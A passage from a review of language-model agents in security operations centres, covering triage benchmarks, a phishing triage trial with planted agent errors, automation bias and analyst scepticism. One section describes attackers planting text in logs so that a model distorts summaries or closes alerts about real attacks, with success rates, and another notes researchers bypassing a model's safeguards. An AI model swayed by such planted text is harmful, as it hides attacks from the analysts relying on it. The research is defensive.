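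*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) found that misreading evidence can be damaging even when a model invents nothing. The study simulated a company of 200 people, with systems modelled on those Google has publicly described using. Conventional software combined weak warning signs into alerts. A language model then read each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some background, and could close the alert if it was at least 70% confident that the activity was benign.

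The conventional software detected 39 attacks over a day and a half of simulated activity. The table shows how many of those attacks had no alerts still open after the model finished.

| System | False positives per day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Gemini 4 with investigation tools | 9.3 | 9 of 39 (23%) |

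The models removed about 90% of the false positives, which would save analysts a lot of work, but they also removed between a third and almost half of the detected attacks. When Gemini 4 could investigate with tools, it kept a few more of the attacks but also more false positives. Gemini 4 is a current model, so the age of the models in the other benchmarks cannot fully explain why they missed attacks.

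Canale found no answer that cited an event missing from the evidence. A reviewer would therefore have caught no errors by checking that the cited records existed, and would have had to judge whether those records justified the conclusion.

In a second version, Canale sent alerts with a high risk score straight to analysts and let the model close others only if its stated confidence was at least 90%. An improved detection stage also tended to raise several alerts for each attack, so wrongly closing one did not necessarily hide the whole attack.

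This version detected 127 attacks over three simulated periods. Of these, 102 would have reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and it lost none of them. The limits helped, but over three new periods Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

### How closely do benchmark alerts resemble live ones?

SIABENCH also tested four models on 135 alerts, of which 55 were real attacks and 80 were false alarms. GPT-5 caught 52 of the attacks and correctly dismissed every false alarm. Its accuracy was 98% on one dataset and 97.1% on the other. GPT-4o-mini scored only 75% and 51.4%, mostly because it mistook harmless traffic for attacks.

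GPT-5's result on SIABENCH looks far better than anything the five designs achieved on ALERT-BENCH, but the SIABENCH agent only has to analyse a file of recorded traffic, usually about 10,000 packets. In ALERT-BENCH, as in a SOC, the agent has to work out where the evidence is. GPT-5 is also newer than GPT-4.1, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from having to find the evidence. GPT-5's safeguards flagged some of the defensive questions as policy violations, and the researchers had to bypass the safeguards to finish the tests. Without the bypass, a SOC might have received refusals, which are at least easy to see.

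Attacks were common in all three studies. They accounted for 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH, 41% in SIABENCH and 57% of those scored in Canale's first test. At the American supercomputing centre described earlier, successful attacks caused almost none of the alerts, although failed attacks were common.

The attacks in ALERT-BENCH are more like that centre's failed attacks than its successful ones. All but five of its attack alerts came from an attacker probing a website for weaknesses. Only two involved an intruder gaining greater control of a machine, and AIDA missed one of them. The 3.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often AIDA would miss a serious intrusion.

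The benchmarks also lack most of the local knowledge analysts use to settle everyday cases, such as whether an administrator had planned maintenance for Tuesday night. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some alerts remain ambiguous without such information. An agent in a real SOC might have access to some of it, but would also have to work with much messier logs. When Canale ran his detection software on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, it found the staged attacks only once without exceeding 100 false positives a day. This tested the software that raises alerts, before any language model read them.

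Errors are also harder to see when an agent must choose between two verdicts. An agent that can answer "uncertain" can show the analyst where it lacks evidence. Eilertsen and colleagues argue that developers should put more effort into eliminating wrong verdicts than into reducing uncertain ones, because an agent that reliably settles some alerts frees analysts to investigate the rest. The argument depends on how many alerts the agent leaves uncertain, since each still takes up an analyst's time.

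### Text planted by an attacker

Logs record what outsiders send to a network, so an attacker can write some of the text that an agent later reads as evidence. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, using GPT-4o-mini and 200 log entries per condition. Planted text distorted the model's summaries much more easily than its verdicts or recommended actions. Distorted summaries are a concern because analysts at the university often kept the agent's text even when they rejected its verdict. If a system's verdict is based only on a summary, a distorted summary could also lead to a wrong verdict.

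Canale tested whether planted text could persuade a model to close an alert about a real attack. Excluding alerts the model closed even without the planted text, it worked within eight attempts in 56% of cases with Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, and within four attempts in 17% of cases with Gemini 4. These percentages come from only 27 and 24 cases, respectively. In the version that limited what the model could close, planted text hid none of the seven attacks tested, because each still had another open alert.

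Checking the draft against the original log, or a screenshot of it, does not reveal this deception, because the log does contain the text. To notice it, the analyst has to ask whether the person under investigation could have written the text.

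## Do analysts notice when the agent is wrong?

To test whether analysts catch an agent's mistakes, researchers need cases where they know the agent is wrong but the analyst doesn't. Benchmarks include the right answers but usually don't involve analysts, and working SOCs rarely learn the right answers to their own investigations. A trial at Microsoft avoided this problem by planting errors in an agent's output.

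### The phishing triage trial

Many organisations ask employees to report suspicious emails, and analysts then pick out the few real attacks. Microsoft built the Security Copilot Phishing Triage Agent for this job. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how the agent affects analysts' decisions. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product, which was not yet generally available. The paper does not name the agent's language model.

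The participants in this experiment, the phishing triage trial, were 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono assigned them at random to three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | What they saw of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Those the agent called malicious came first | Its verdict, a short explanation and its approximate accuracy |
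| Blind | 59 | Same as for the Aware group | Nothing, and they did not know that an agent had set the order |

Each analyst judged a queue of 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had examined all 93 and found 11 malicious. For each email, the analyst could open a folder containing screenshots, the email's text and links, and safe copies of any attachments. The analyst had to choose "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not change an answer later. In the Aware group, the agent's verdict appeared on the main page, but its explanation was in a separate file in the folder, so an analyst could easily see the verdict without reading the explanation.

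The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono created errors to study by reversing some of its verdicts and replacing the explanations to match. For example, he gave an attack that imitated a Microsoft 365 message the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He made sure that nothing in the borrowed explanation obviously conflicted with the email, so an analyst had to examine the email itself to catch the error.

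Every queue contained five attacks, one of which the agent called benign, and 20 harmless emails, one of which it called malicious. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct, which matched the queue (four out of five, and 19 out of 20). An attentive analyst therefore had reason to expect about one missed attack among the 20 emails the agent called benign.

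Analysts earned four points for each attack they identified and one for each harmless email. Bono ranked them on points and on speed, and multiplied the two rankings to set their pay. The top tenth received $85, and those outside the top 30% received $35 if they had made an honest effort. He excluded another 13 people who scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing.

### Wrong benign verdicts misled the analysts

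The table shows how often each group misjudged the same types of email. The Control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its results show how hard the emails were to judge without them. The p-value is the probability of a difference between groups at least this large if the agent had no effect.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Control group wrong | Aware group wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
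| Attack | Benign (planted error) | 17% | 46% | 0.001 |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 48% | 54% | 0.568 |
| Attack | Malicious (correct) | 18% | 12% | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Benign (correct) | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |

When the agent wrongly called an attack email benign, 46% of the Aware group (about 26 of 56 analysts) missed the attack, compared with 17% of the Control group (about 9 of 52), who worked without the agent. Each analyst saw only one such email. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of analysts agreed, but 48% of the Control group made the same mistake unaided. That difference could easily be due to chance.

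Bono concludes that the analysts did not accept the agent's verdicts of "malicious" without checking them. He found that the Aware group spent 53% longer on each malicious email, about 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they add up to the reported totals only if they are minutes.) The order of the emails may explain part of the extra time. Most of the Aware group's malicious emails were among the first five, when the task was new, while the Control group's were spread throughout the queue.

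The contrast between the two kinds of planted error is less certain than the p-values suggest. A rough calculation from the percentages gives a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 46 percentage points for the effect of a wrong benign verdict, and of −13 to 25 points for the effect of a wrong malicious one. A direct test of whether the two effects differ gives a p-value of about 0.07. Only five harmless emails had planted errors, and they were unusually hard. Nearly half of the Control group misjudged them, so the agent had less room to make things worse. The trial is good evidence that wrong benign verdicts mislead analysts, but it does not establish that wrong malicious verdicts do not.

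The order of the emails could also have contributed to the missed attacks. In the Aware group, the attack the agent had called benign was mixed in with 19 harmless emails, and analysts may pay less attention after a long run of harmless ones. The Blind group saw its emails in the same order but without verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. However, Bono's published comparison of errors covers only the Aware and Control groups. The increase from 17% to 46% therefore reflects the combined effect of the order, the verdict and the explanation.

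### Did analysts see less, or demand more evidence?

Analysts might miss more attacks because they have become worse at telling attacks from harmless emails, or because they are just as good at it but want stronger evidence before calling an email malicious. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions made from uncertain evidence, measures these separately. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell the two kinds of email apart, and the threshold is how suspicious an email must look before the person calls it malicious.

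*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. It gives these formulas for sensitivity (*d′*) and the threshold (*c*):

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of attacks that analysts detect, and *F* is the share of harmless emails they wrongly call malicious. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of zero means the person is guessing. A person with a threshold of zero favours neither answer, and a person with a higher threshold is more reluctant to call an email malicious.

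The next table applies these formulas to the emails that the agent called benign. The last two rows are calculated from Bono's percentages and do not appear in his paper.

| | Control group | Aware group |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected (*H*) | 83% | 54% |
| False alarms (*F*) | 35% | 14% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Threshold (*c*) | −0.28 | 0.49 |

For the Aware group, *z*(54%) is 0.10 and *z*(14%) is −1.08. Sensitivity is the difference between them, 1.18, and the threshold is half their sum with the sign reversed, 0.49.

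Analysts could apparently still tell attacks from harmless emails almost as well as before (their sensitivity barely changed), but the agent's benign verdict made them want much more evidence before they disagreed (their threshold rose sharply). The rise in the threshold is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The sensitivity figures are less precise because each analyst saw only one planted attack of this kind, and the data are consistent with anything from no change to a fall of about 0.7.

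Detections fell by 35% and false alarms by 60%, which suggests that analysts as a group were still responding to what was in the emails. If some had copied the agent without looking while the others worked as usual, both would have fallen by the same proportion, because an analyst who copies a benign verdict makes neither a detection nor a false alarm. Some analysts may still have copied some verdicts.

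### When a higher threshold makes sense

Suppose the agent calls 1,000 emails benign and 50 of them are attacks, which matches its 95% accuracy in the trial. At the Control group's rates, analysts would catch about 42 of the attacks and wrongly flag 333 harmless emails. At the Aware group's rates, they would catch 27 and wrongly flag 133. With the agent's verdicts, analysts would raise 200 fewer false alarms but miss about 15 more attacks.

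Under the trial's pay scheme, this was a good trade because analysts lost four points for a missed attack and one for a false alarm. It would be a bad trade for any SOC where a missed attack does more than 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is probably true of most SOCs.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for the best threshold. With the trial's points, it simplifies to:

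β\* = (odds that the email is harmless) × (points for a harmless email ÷ points for an attack)

The result, β\*, is a likelihood ratio. If it is 3, for example, an analyst should call an email malicious only when its contents are at least three times as likely to occur in an attack as in a harmless email.

Without the agent, the odds that an email in the queue was harmless were 20 to 5, so β\* was 4 × ¼ = 1. After a benign verdict, the odds were 19 to 1, so β\* rose to 4.75. Analysts therefore had good reason to be more reluctant to call an email malicious after seeing a benign verdict. In the same units, the actual thresholds were about 0.7 for the Control group and 1.8 for the Aware group. The Aware analysts moved in the right direction, but not as far as the points justified.

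Older experiments found the same tendency. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) summarises research in which people adjusted their thresholds too little to the odds and the payoffs, a pattern called "sluggish beta". In one early study, participants listened for a sound while a visual cue indicated when it was likely. Their thresholds differed with and without the cue, but by less than they should have.

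An analyst in the trial who copied all of the agent's verdicts would have finished very quickly and scored 35 out of 40 points. Average scores, calculated from the error rates, were about 33 in the Aware group and 29 in the Control group, so on points alone, the Aware analysts trusted the agent too little.

The stakes can reverse that judgement. If a missed attack cost 100 times as much as a false alarm, β\* after a benign verdict would be 0.19, far below the threshold either group used. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines over-reliance as a threshold too lenient towards the AI for the stakes involved. A SOC that applied the trial's results without considering its pay scheme could therefore misjudge how much its analysts should trust an agent. The trial also cannot show how far analysts would have changed their thresholds if a missed attack had threatened their own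 employer.

### Does expertise protect?

The university SOC gave its agent only to more experienced analysts, but in the phishing triage trial, analysts with less than a year's experience detected attacks at a rate 8 to 9 percentage points higher than the others. Bono suggests that junior analysts spend more of their working time on reported phishing emails. Recent practice at a task may matter more than seniority, although Bono does not report whether junior analysts were also better at resisting the planted errors.

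The Aware group had fewer of these junior analysts than the Control group (11 of 56, compared with 16 of 52). This imbalance could account for about one point of the 29-point increase in missed attacks.

Some researchers suspect that automation bias is largely a product of artificial experiments. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Many of the positive findings came from paid online workers doing tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. A few studies of experts doing realistic work did find some bias, but the evidence was much weaker. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that participants often do not review the AI's advice when they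 have no incentive to.

That explanation is plausible, but the survey compares only about a dozen studies, which differed in many other ways. The phishing triage trial also fits it badly. Its participants were professionals doing a task from their own profession, and they earned more for accurate answers, yet a wrong benign verdict led many of them to miss an attack.

Medical studies have found large effects among specialists too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

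| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so experience made a clear difference only when the AI was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI got wrong.

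The effect was smaller in a dermatology study. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians, most with several years of specialist experience, answered questions before and after seeing an answer from Llama-4 Scout, an open model. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, physicians kept their answer only 64.6% of the time. Because the researchers recorded first answers, they could see individual physicians abandon a correct judgement, which the phishing triage trial could show only by comparing groups.

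The size of the effect also depends on how researchers count it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cut-off used in genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer that matched the AI's. In another 29, the AI's estimate led an expert to correct a wrong answer.

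The 7% is a share of all assessments, including many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. It is therefore not comparable with the 46% in the phishing triage trial, which is based only on wrong verdicts. The 38 experts might also have changed some of their answers without the AI, since people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart.

Half of the pathology assessments had a ten-second countdown. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, but it raised their average error from 19 to 28 percentage points. This may matter for SOCs, where analysts often work through long queues, although a queue is a different kind of pressure from a visible countdown.

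More experienced pathologists moved their estimates less towards the AI's. That would protect them from its errors but could also make them ignore good advice. An expert who always discounts an AI by the same amount has not become better at noticing when it is wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answer. Across all trials, including those where the advice was right, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

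Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in decision-making and AI may have helped. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but this could not remove every difference in skill or motivation.

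The cadets and the public reportedly rejected correct advice at about the same rate, 44% and 45%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper appears to count anyone who did not switch, including people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. The figures don't suggest that the cadets, who resisted bad advice, were also more willing than the public to accept good advice.

Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered clinicians' accuracy even though the clinicians had been trained in AI. Across these studies, expertise usually reduces the harm from wrong advice but does not remove it. None of them tested whether knowledge of a particular network helps analysts catch an agent's errors. Such knowledge might help more than general experience, since analysts at the university often corrected the agent with facts it could not look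 up.

### What the university's logs can show

Banstola and colleagues conclude that the analysts in the university SOC study remained vigilant. An analyst caught the subdomain the agent had invented, and analysts often changed its verdicts and recommendations. They were also suspicious of the agent's early reports, which described the results of its searches without showing them. This is good evidence that the analysts did not accept everything the agent produced.

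The analysts' objections don't show what share of the agent's errors they caught, because nobody knows how many errors it made. If an error looked like an ordinary finding, the researchers would learn of it only when an analyst objected. One known error could therefore mean that the agent made one error and the analysts caught it, or that it made ten and they missed nine.

Some errors that nobody noticed at the time could still be found in the logs. The system kept the raw response to every tool call, so a researcher could look for invented details by comparing each address and name in a draft with those responses. A wrong benign verdict is much harder to find. Every record in the draft may be genuine, and the missing evidence may be in a system that neither the agent nor the analyst searched. The SOC might discover the mistake only if it noticed something else the attacker did, possibly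 months later.

The analysts' visible disagreements are also little help in understanding missed attacks. Almost all of their changes made the agent's verdict milder, so they were clearly willing to overrule an agent that overstated a threat. But the danger in the phishing triage trial came from an agent that understated threats, and the university's analysts never changed a benign verdict.

By comparison, the Aware analysts in the trial rejected 14% of the agent's correct benign verdicts. At that rate, the university's analysts would have rejected about five of their agent's 38 benign verdicts even if all of them were right, and the probability of rejecting none would have been about 0.3%. The analysts may have had good reason to accept them all. Their agent could answer "uncertain" and probably did so for many doubtful alerts, so its benign verdicts would have covered clearer cases than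 those in the trial. The analysts also knew their own network. But they would have produced the same record if they had paid little attention to benign drafts.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) measures human influence as the share of uncertainty about the final outcome that remains once the machine's output is known. The share is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the outcome and 1 if it has no bearing on it.

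The measure is about 0.56 for the university SOC study, calculated from its published table of verdicts. The analysts therefore had considerable influence overall, but all of it came from tickets that the agent had called uncertain or malicious. When the agent called a ticket benign, the filed verdict always matched.

The interface recorded what analysts typed, which tools the agent called and how long each ticket took. These records are weak evidence of what analysts checked. Analysts seldom sent the agent a follow-up message, but they could inspect its evidence without one. A long gap before closing a ticket might mean that the analyst was reading carefully or was away from their desk.

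Banstola and colleagues point out that the SOC had not officially approved the agent and that analysts used it at their own risk, which may also have encouraged caution. They say trust might change if managers formally adopted it. By the last two weeks, one of the heaviest users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", using the researchers' name for the agent. That analyst had come to depend on the agent for everyday work but may still have been checking it.

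A SOC could measure vigilance more directly by adapting Microsoft's method, occasionally attaching a wrong verdict to an old or simulated alert whose answer it already knew and recording whether the analyst objected. Most of these verdicts would need to call a real threat benign, since ordinary disagreements already show how analysts respond when the agent overstates a threat. The SOC would need more than a few tests, because if analysts caught 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

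## Why do analysts reject sound suggestions?

In the phishing triage trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts rejected 12% of its correct malicious verdicts and 14% of its correct benign ones. Because most of the agent's verdicts were correct, about three-quarters of the verdicts that analysts rejected were right (calculated from Bono's figures). Some analysts may have rejected correct malicious verdicts because the email fooled them rather than because they distrusted the agent, since the Control group, which never saw a verdict, missed 18% of the same attacks.

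Most SOCs cannot make this calculation, because their logs do not show whether the agent was right. If the agent wrote "malicious" and the analyst filed "benign", the log entry looks the same in all of these cases:

| What happened | Was the rejection a mistake? |
|---|---|
| The agent misread the evidence | No |
| The agent lacked a fact about the network that the analyst knew | No |
| The agent and the analyst agreed on the facts but used "malicious" differently | It depends on the SOC's definition |
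| The agent had correctly identified an attack | Yes, this is under-reliance |

### Facts the agent could not look up

The 15 Cloudflare tunnel alerts that the university's analysts changed from uncertain to benign are the clearest example of missing local knowledge. The agent had no information that students there often open tunnels. Banstola and colleagues call this a missing prior rather than a failure of reasoning. A prior is the probability that something is true before considering the evidence in the case.

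An invented example shows how much the prior matters. Suppose the outside address has no reports against it, which is half as likely for an attacker's tunnel as for a harmless one. At a bank whose staff have no reason to open tunnels, perhaps one tunnel in ten belongs to an attacker, and the clean record lowers that chance to about one in 19. At a university, where perhaps one in 1,000 does, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. The bank should probably keep investigating, but the university can probably close the ticket. The agent did not know which of these networks it was watching, so its verdict of "uncertain" was sensible, as was "benign" from an analyst who did know.

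Local knowledge can also mislead analysts. An analyst who closes every tunnel alert because students often use tunnels will eventually close one from an infected laptop. This rule is much safer if the analyst also checks that it fits the case, for example that the device belongs to a student and not to the finance office. None of the researchers' 30 codes covers whether analysts made this check.

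In the practitioner interviews by Thurner and colleagues, a SOC manager described a similar problem. A language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups, which were large, encrypted transfers and can look like data theft. Staff knew the backup schedule, but the model didn't have it. This problem should be easier to fix than the one at the university, because someone could give the model the written backup schedule, while knowledge of what students usually do may exist only in analysts' heads.

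One analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study had tried language models for triage and found them too generic for his customers' unusual systems. About half of the participants attributed unreliable output to poor context, and some of them blamed the SOC for not supplying the right data. Thurner and colleagues caution that the participants were experts in security, not in language models, and may have misjudged the causes.

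### When the agent and the analyst agree on the facts

On seven tickets at the university, the agent concluded "malicious" but the analyst filed "benign". One was the clear error described earlier, and the other six were judgement calls.

Four of the six concerned traffic that the firewall had already blocked. The traffic came from outside the university and matched a signature for command-and-control messages, which attackers use to direct infected machines. Its source addresses had clean reputations and belonged to large cloud providers such as Amazon and Google.

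The agent was probably right if "malicious" describes what the sender was trying to do, but the analysts were right if it describes what happened to the university, because the attack was blocked. The address's clean reputation is weak evidence, since almost anyone can rent an address from a cloud provider.

A failed attack does not clearly fit any of the three verdicts of benign, uncertain and malicious. In their study of the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues counted failed attacks separately from successful attacks and benign triggers. If the university had used a separate category for failed attacks, the agent and the analysts might have agreed on all four tickets.

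The label also affects later work. A colleague who searches old tickets for attempts by the same sender could overlook one marked "benign". A manager who uses closed tickets to score the agent would count four errors when only the definitions differed.

The seven conflicts include one clearly justified rejection and no clear case of under-reliance. This is only weak evidence that under-reliance was rare, because the researchers described just these seven of the 36 changed verdicts in detail.

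### The reasons practitioners give

Tickets show what analysts changed but seldom why. Thurner and colleagues asked practitioners directly, in interviews that averaged 79 minutes and took place between January 2025 and April 2026. They interviewed seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three "red teamers", who test an organisation's defences by attacking them. Participants listed possible uses for language models, ranked them by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow, and then had to argue against their own design. German public bodies and a company, nicos AG, supported the work.

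Most participants wanted a model to help with triage, not do it for them. They rated report writing as useful and feasible, but incident analysis as much less feasible. Managers tended to stress the value of automation, while analysts stressed the need to check the output.

One exception was an analyst who argued that responding late is riskier than letting a model make mistakes, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another was the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, who had already automated part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts. These alerts fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

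Unclear accountability could also lead an analyst to reject a suggestion that is probably right. One security chief asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. The chief said a customer whose files had been encrypted by attackers would want accountability and would not care about the technology. Analysts can explain the reasoning behind their own mistakes, but they may struggle to defend a conclusion they accepted from a model without fully understanding it.

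The researchers turned away three interview volunteers who had never used language models, so the study provides little evidence about people who refuse to try them. It also focused on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so complaints about missing context may apply less to an agent that can search the organisation's logs.

In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025 about language models in security operations. Nearly all came from one large cybersecurity forum. The next table shows how many posts expressed a positive or negative opinion on each topic.

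| Topic | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 174 | 97 |
| Efficiency | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

These practitioners mostly thought the tools were capable and fast but did not trust them to be right. The reliability figures are probably too negative, because people are more likely to post about a tool when it fails. Some also complained that checking the output cancelled out the time saved.

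Nath and colleagues conclude that reluctance to give these tools more autonomy comes from experience with unreliable output, not from abstract distrust. Their data on why people did not adopt the tools mostly support this. In 20 posts, people said they or their organisation had evaluated a tool and decided against it, mainly because of its performance or cost. In another 11, people preferred conventional automation, and in ten they described restrictions set by their employer. Only nine posts expressed general opposition to language models, usually with little explanation. However, the researchers counted posts, not people, and could not verify anyone's job.

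A larger survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also found that errors are common. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that about 65% of the 536 security and IT professionals surveyed said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. The share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. This need not mean that the tools got worse, since far more organisations were using them.

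Trust varied with the task. 49% of respondents were confident in AI to classify threats without human involvement, but only 30% were confident in it to confirm that a threat is real. An analyst who accepts an agent's evidence but changes its verdict makes a similar distinction.

Only about a tenth of the respondents were SOC analysts, and every respondent's organisation was using AI or planning to. The questions covered many kinds of AI tool besides investigation agents. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI agents to SOCs. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Microsoft and Google.

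The interviews, the Reddit posts and the survey all suggest that practitioners become sceptical after seeing tools make mistakes. None of them can show whether that scepticism is proportionate, because a team that AI misled 20 times in a year may have received 50 suggestions or 50,000.

### An older distrust of machine alarms

Security staff were wary of machine learning long before they had language models. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning for security, noted that the industry had been slow to adopt such systems despite their unprecedented performance. Earlier studies of practitioners, summarised by Thurner and colleagues, attributed the low adoption to unreliable alarms and to models that nobody could test well enough for a high-security environment.

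Analysts who have spent years closing false alarms may be as skeptical of an agent's verdicts as they are of alerts. That would be reasonable at first, but an agent that investigates an alert has more information than the detector that raised it, so its verdict may deserve more trust than the alert did.

The earlier doubts often led organisations to reject the tools altogether. Many of the practitioners interviewed had similar doubts but wanted to adopt language models anyway because they feared falling behind competitors and attackers. If organisations adopt tools that their analysts do not trust, those analysts will show more of their scepticism when they handle individual tickets.

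### Scepticism as a safeguard

Rejecting some sound suggestions may be worthwhile if it helps analysts catch the bad ones. The five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed so many attacks that an analyst would have had good reason to doubt their benign verdicts. Most participants in the practitioner interviews also thought that models should lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. Analysts who work with a model that leans this way should expect to reject many of its malicious verdicts.

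In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, Bromiley advises analysts to learn how a tool tends to fail and to verify "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". By this standard, doubt is more useful in some cases than in others, and the phishing triage trial gives a rough idea of which. The next table applies the error rates of the group that saw the agent's verdicts to 100 analysts with 25 emails each. It uses the trial's scoring of four points for an attack and one for a harmless email.

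| Agent's verdict | Emails | Verdicts rejected | Effect of the rejections on points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, correct | 1,900 | 266 | −266 |
| Benign, wrong | 100 | 54 | +216 |
| Malicious, correct | 400 | 48 | −192 |
| Malicious, wrong | 100 | 46 | +46 |

By rejecting benign verdicts, the analysts caught 54 attacks that the agent had missed, but also raised 266 false alarms. They lost slightly more points than they gained. Their scepticism was still worthwhile if a missed attack does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm, which is likely in most SOCs.

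The analysts' doubts about malicious verdicts were much less useful. By rejecting these verdicts, they correctly cleared 46 harmless emails but dismissed 48 real attacks. This ratio depends on what share of the agent's malicious verdicts are false alarms. If only one in ten of its malicious verdicts were correct, analysts who rejected verdicts at the same rates would clear about 35 harmless emails for every attack they dismissed.

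A calculation in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. It assumes human reviewers recognise 90% of real attacks. When they review all of a detection system's alerts instead of about an eighth, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%. In the model, reviewers can dismiss alerts but cannot add ones the system missed, so their mistakes can only lower detection.

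The university's analysts almost always made the agent's verdicts milder and never overturned a benign one. This kind of scepticism mainly saves work. It protects against missed attacks only if analysts also question benign verdicts.

### Telling useful doubt from wasteful doubt

To find out whether analysts' scepticism is useful, a SOC would have to compare how often they reject wrong verdicts with how often they reject correct ones. In the trial, analysts rejected 54% of wrong benign verdicts and 14% of correct ones, so their scepticism was fairly selective. If the two rates had been equal, it would have been no more useful than rejecting verdicts at random.

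To make this comparison, a SOC needs to know the right answers. It could get them from the planted errors or independent reinvestigations described earlier.

Analysts could also record why they changed a verdict, choosing from a short list such as "agent misread the evidence", "known local activity" or "attack already blocked". A second person would need to check these reasons, because an analyst who wrongly dismisses an attack may sincerely believe it was normal activity. They could check, for example, whether a backup was really on the schedule or whether the firewall had really dropped the traffic. If nobody could confirm the reasons for many of the changes, the SOC would have some evidence of under-reliance.

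Few organisations collect this sort of evidence. In the SANS survey, 45% of respondents measured the time or money AI saved, but only 25% tracked the share of real threats it caught, and only 17% tracked its false-positive rate. Bromiley found that 41% ran AI analyses in parallel with their existing systems, which would at least show where the two disagreed.

The value of a rejection also depends on what else the analyst could have done with the time. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a Dropzone AI survey which found that 55% of security alerts are never investigated or validated. Dropzone AI sells these agents and benefits from that finding, but if it is even roughly right, an analyst who spends half an hour redoing a sound investigation may be leaving another alert unopened.

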